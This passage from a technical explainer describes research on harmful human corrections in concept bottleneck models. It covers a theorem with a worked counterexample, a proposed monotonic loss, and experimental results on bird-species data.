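In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga among the authors, showed that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harmful corrections. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average task loss after those corrections and R_∅ is the average loss before any. A positive value means that accurate information from a person has made the predictions worse.

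Their theorem states that this harm can be as large as one likes while localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes. The proof constructs an example. A known concept C and a missing factor U are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The task is to predict the number

Y = C + bU

where b is a large constant. The encoder's guess, Ĉ, is wrong with a small probability p. Its side channel, Z, does not store U. It stores whether Ĉ and U differ, with 1 for "different" and 0 for "the same". The label predictor can recover U by comparing Z with Ĉ, and this works even when Ĉ is wrong, because Z was computed from the same wrong guess.

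Let b be 100, and suppose that C and U are both 1 but the encoder guesses Ĉ = 0. Since the guess and U differ, Z is 1:

| | Concept value | Side channel Z | Recovered U | Prediction | True Y | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 | 10,000 |

The correction fixes the concept but not the side channel, which is still defined relative to the old guess. The label predictor therefore compares Z with the wrong reference and infers the opposite value of U. If p is 0.01, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 100. The shortfall in sufficiency is the entropy of an event with probability p, here about 0.08 bits. Decreasing p reduces the shortfall, and increasing b can keep the harm arbitrarily large.

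This shows that the amount of information lost is a poor guide to the harm. Losing 0.08 bits about U does great harm if the penalty for an error about U is 10,000. But the result is narrower than "arbitrarily large harm" suggests, because the label predictor gives a wrong answer with probability p both before and after the correction, and only the size of its mistakes grows. If the task were scored only on accuracy, this example would show no harm.

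The theorem also concerns the conditions, not the training method. An encoder that stored U itself would make every fully corrected prediction exact, and the full-correction loss would favour it over the encoder in the proof. Verghese and colleagues tested separately, by experiment, whether that loss prevents harm in practice.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

The full-correction loss covers only the case where every concept is correct. Few people will check 50 or 100 concepts for one image. A user is more likely to correct two or three, and the loss does not directly constrain the model's predictions in that case.

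Verghese and colleagues began with artificial data in which they could vary how much the task depended on missing concepts. The data had five named concepts, so they could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. Without any special loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than making no correction. The full-correction loss made the final state better than the starting point, but harmful states remained along the way.

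They therefore added a monotonic loss, which penalises each correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the task losses before and after correcting one more concept. Suppose three corrections take the task loss from 1.0 to 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.5. The full-correction loss depends only on the final 0.5. The monotonic loss penalises the second correction by 0.1 and does not penalise the other two. There are too many possible corrections to check them all, so training samples five for each batch, with anything from none to all but one of the concepts already corrected.

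The encoder could in principle reduce this penalty by changing its concept predictions, which would make them less accurate. To prevent this, the monotonic loss adjusts only the side channel and the label predictor.

The main test used the 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts mentioned earlier. An existing CLIP network encoded the photographs, and each model had a side channel of 32 activations. For every concept set, the researchers trained one model with neither extra loss, one with the full-correction loss, and one with both. They then corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders for each model:

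| | Full-correction loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful state on the way | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest harm on the way, average over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species right before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The monotonic loss removed most of the harm and barely reduced accuracy. The models with neither loss identified 77.94% of the birds. Their concept error was slightly lower, at 0.1410, so the full-correction loss made the concept predictions a little worse in this test.

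The 91.2% includes orders whose effects are far too small to notice, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss over the test photographs is ever more than 0.00000001 above its starting value. Even the largest harm, 0.0054 nats, lowers the typical probability of the correct species by only about half a percent. But these losses are averages over 2,374 photographs, and a correction that improves predictions for most birds but makes them much worse for a few can leave the average almost unchanged.

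This also explains how other studies can report that corrections help steadily. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* shows accuracy rising with every additional group of corrected concepts in models trained with its information penalty. Average accuracy can rise with each correction even if some orders of correction make the model temporarily worse, and a small rise in task loss may not change any of the model's answers.

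Leakage is also not the only cause of this harm. Correcting one concept while leaving a related one wrong can produce a combination absent from the label predictor's training data, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Verghese and colleagues note that this can happen even with a complete concept set. They also took concept labels from individual photographs rather than the majority vote within each species, so some "true" values were probably wrong. However, missing concepts made harmful corrections more common and were associated with greater harm, both while concepts were being corrected and once all 50 were correct.

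With neither extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average task loss by 0.0198 nats. The full-correction loss turned this into a decrease of 0.0019. Correction no longer did harm, but a person who supplied 50 true facts about a bird would hardly change the model's prediction, probably because the side channel already provides most of what the label predictor needs. Verghese and colleagues gave the full-correction loss a weight of 1 on CUB, while Espinosa Zarlenga's selection method gave 5 or 10, so a larger weight might have made the named concepts affect the prediction more.
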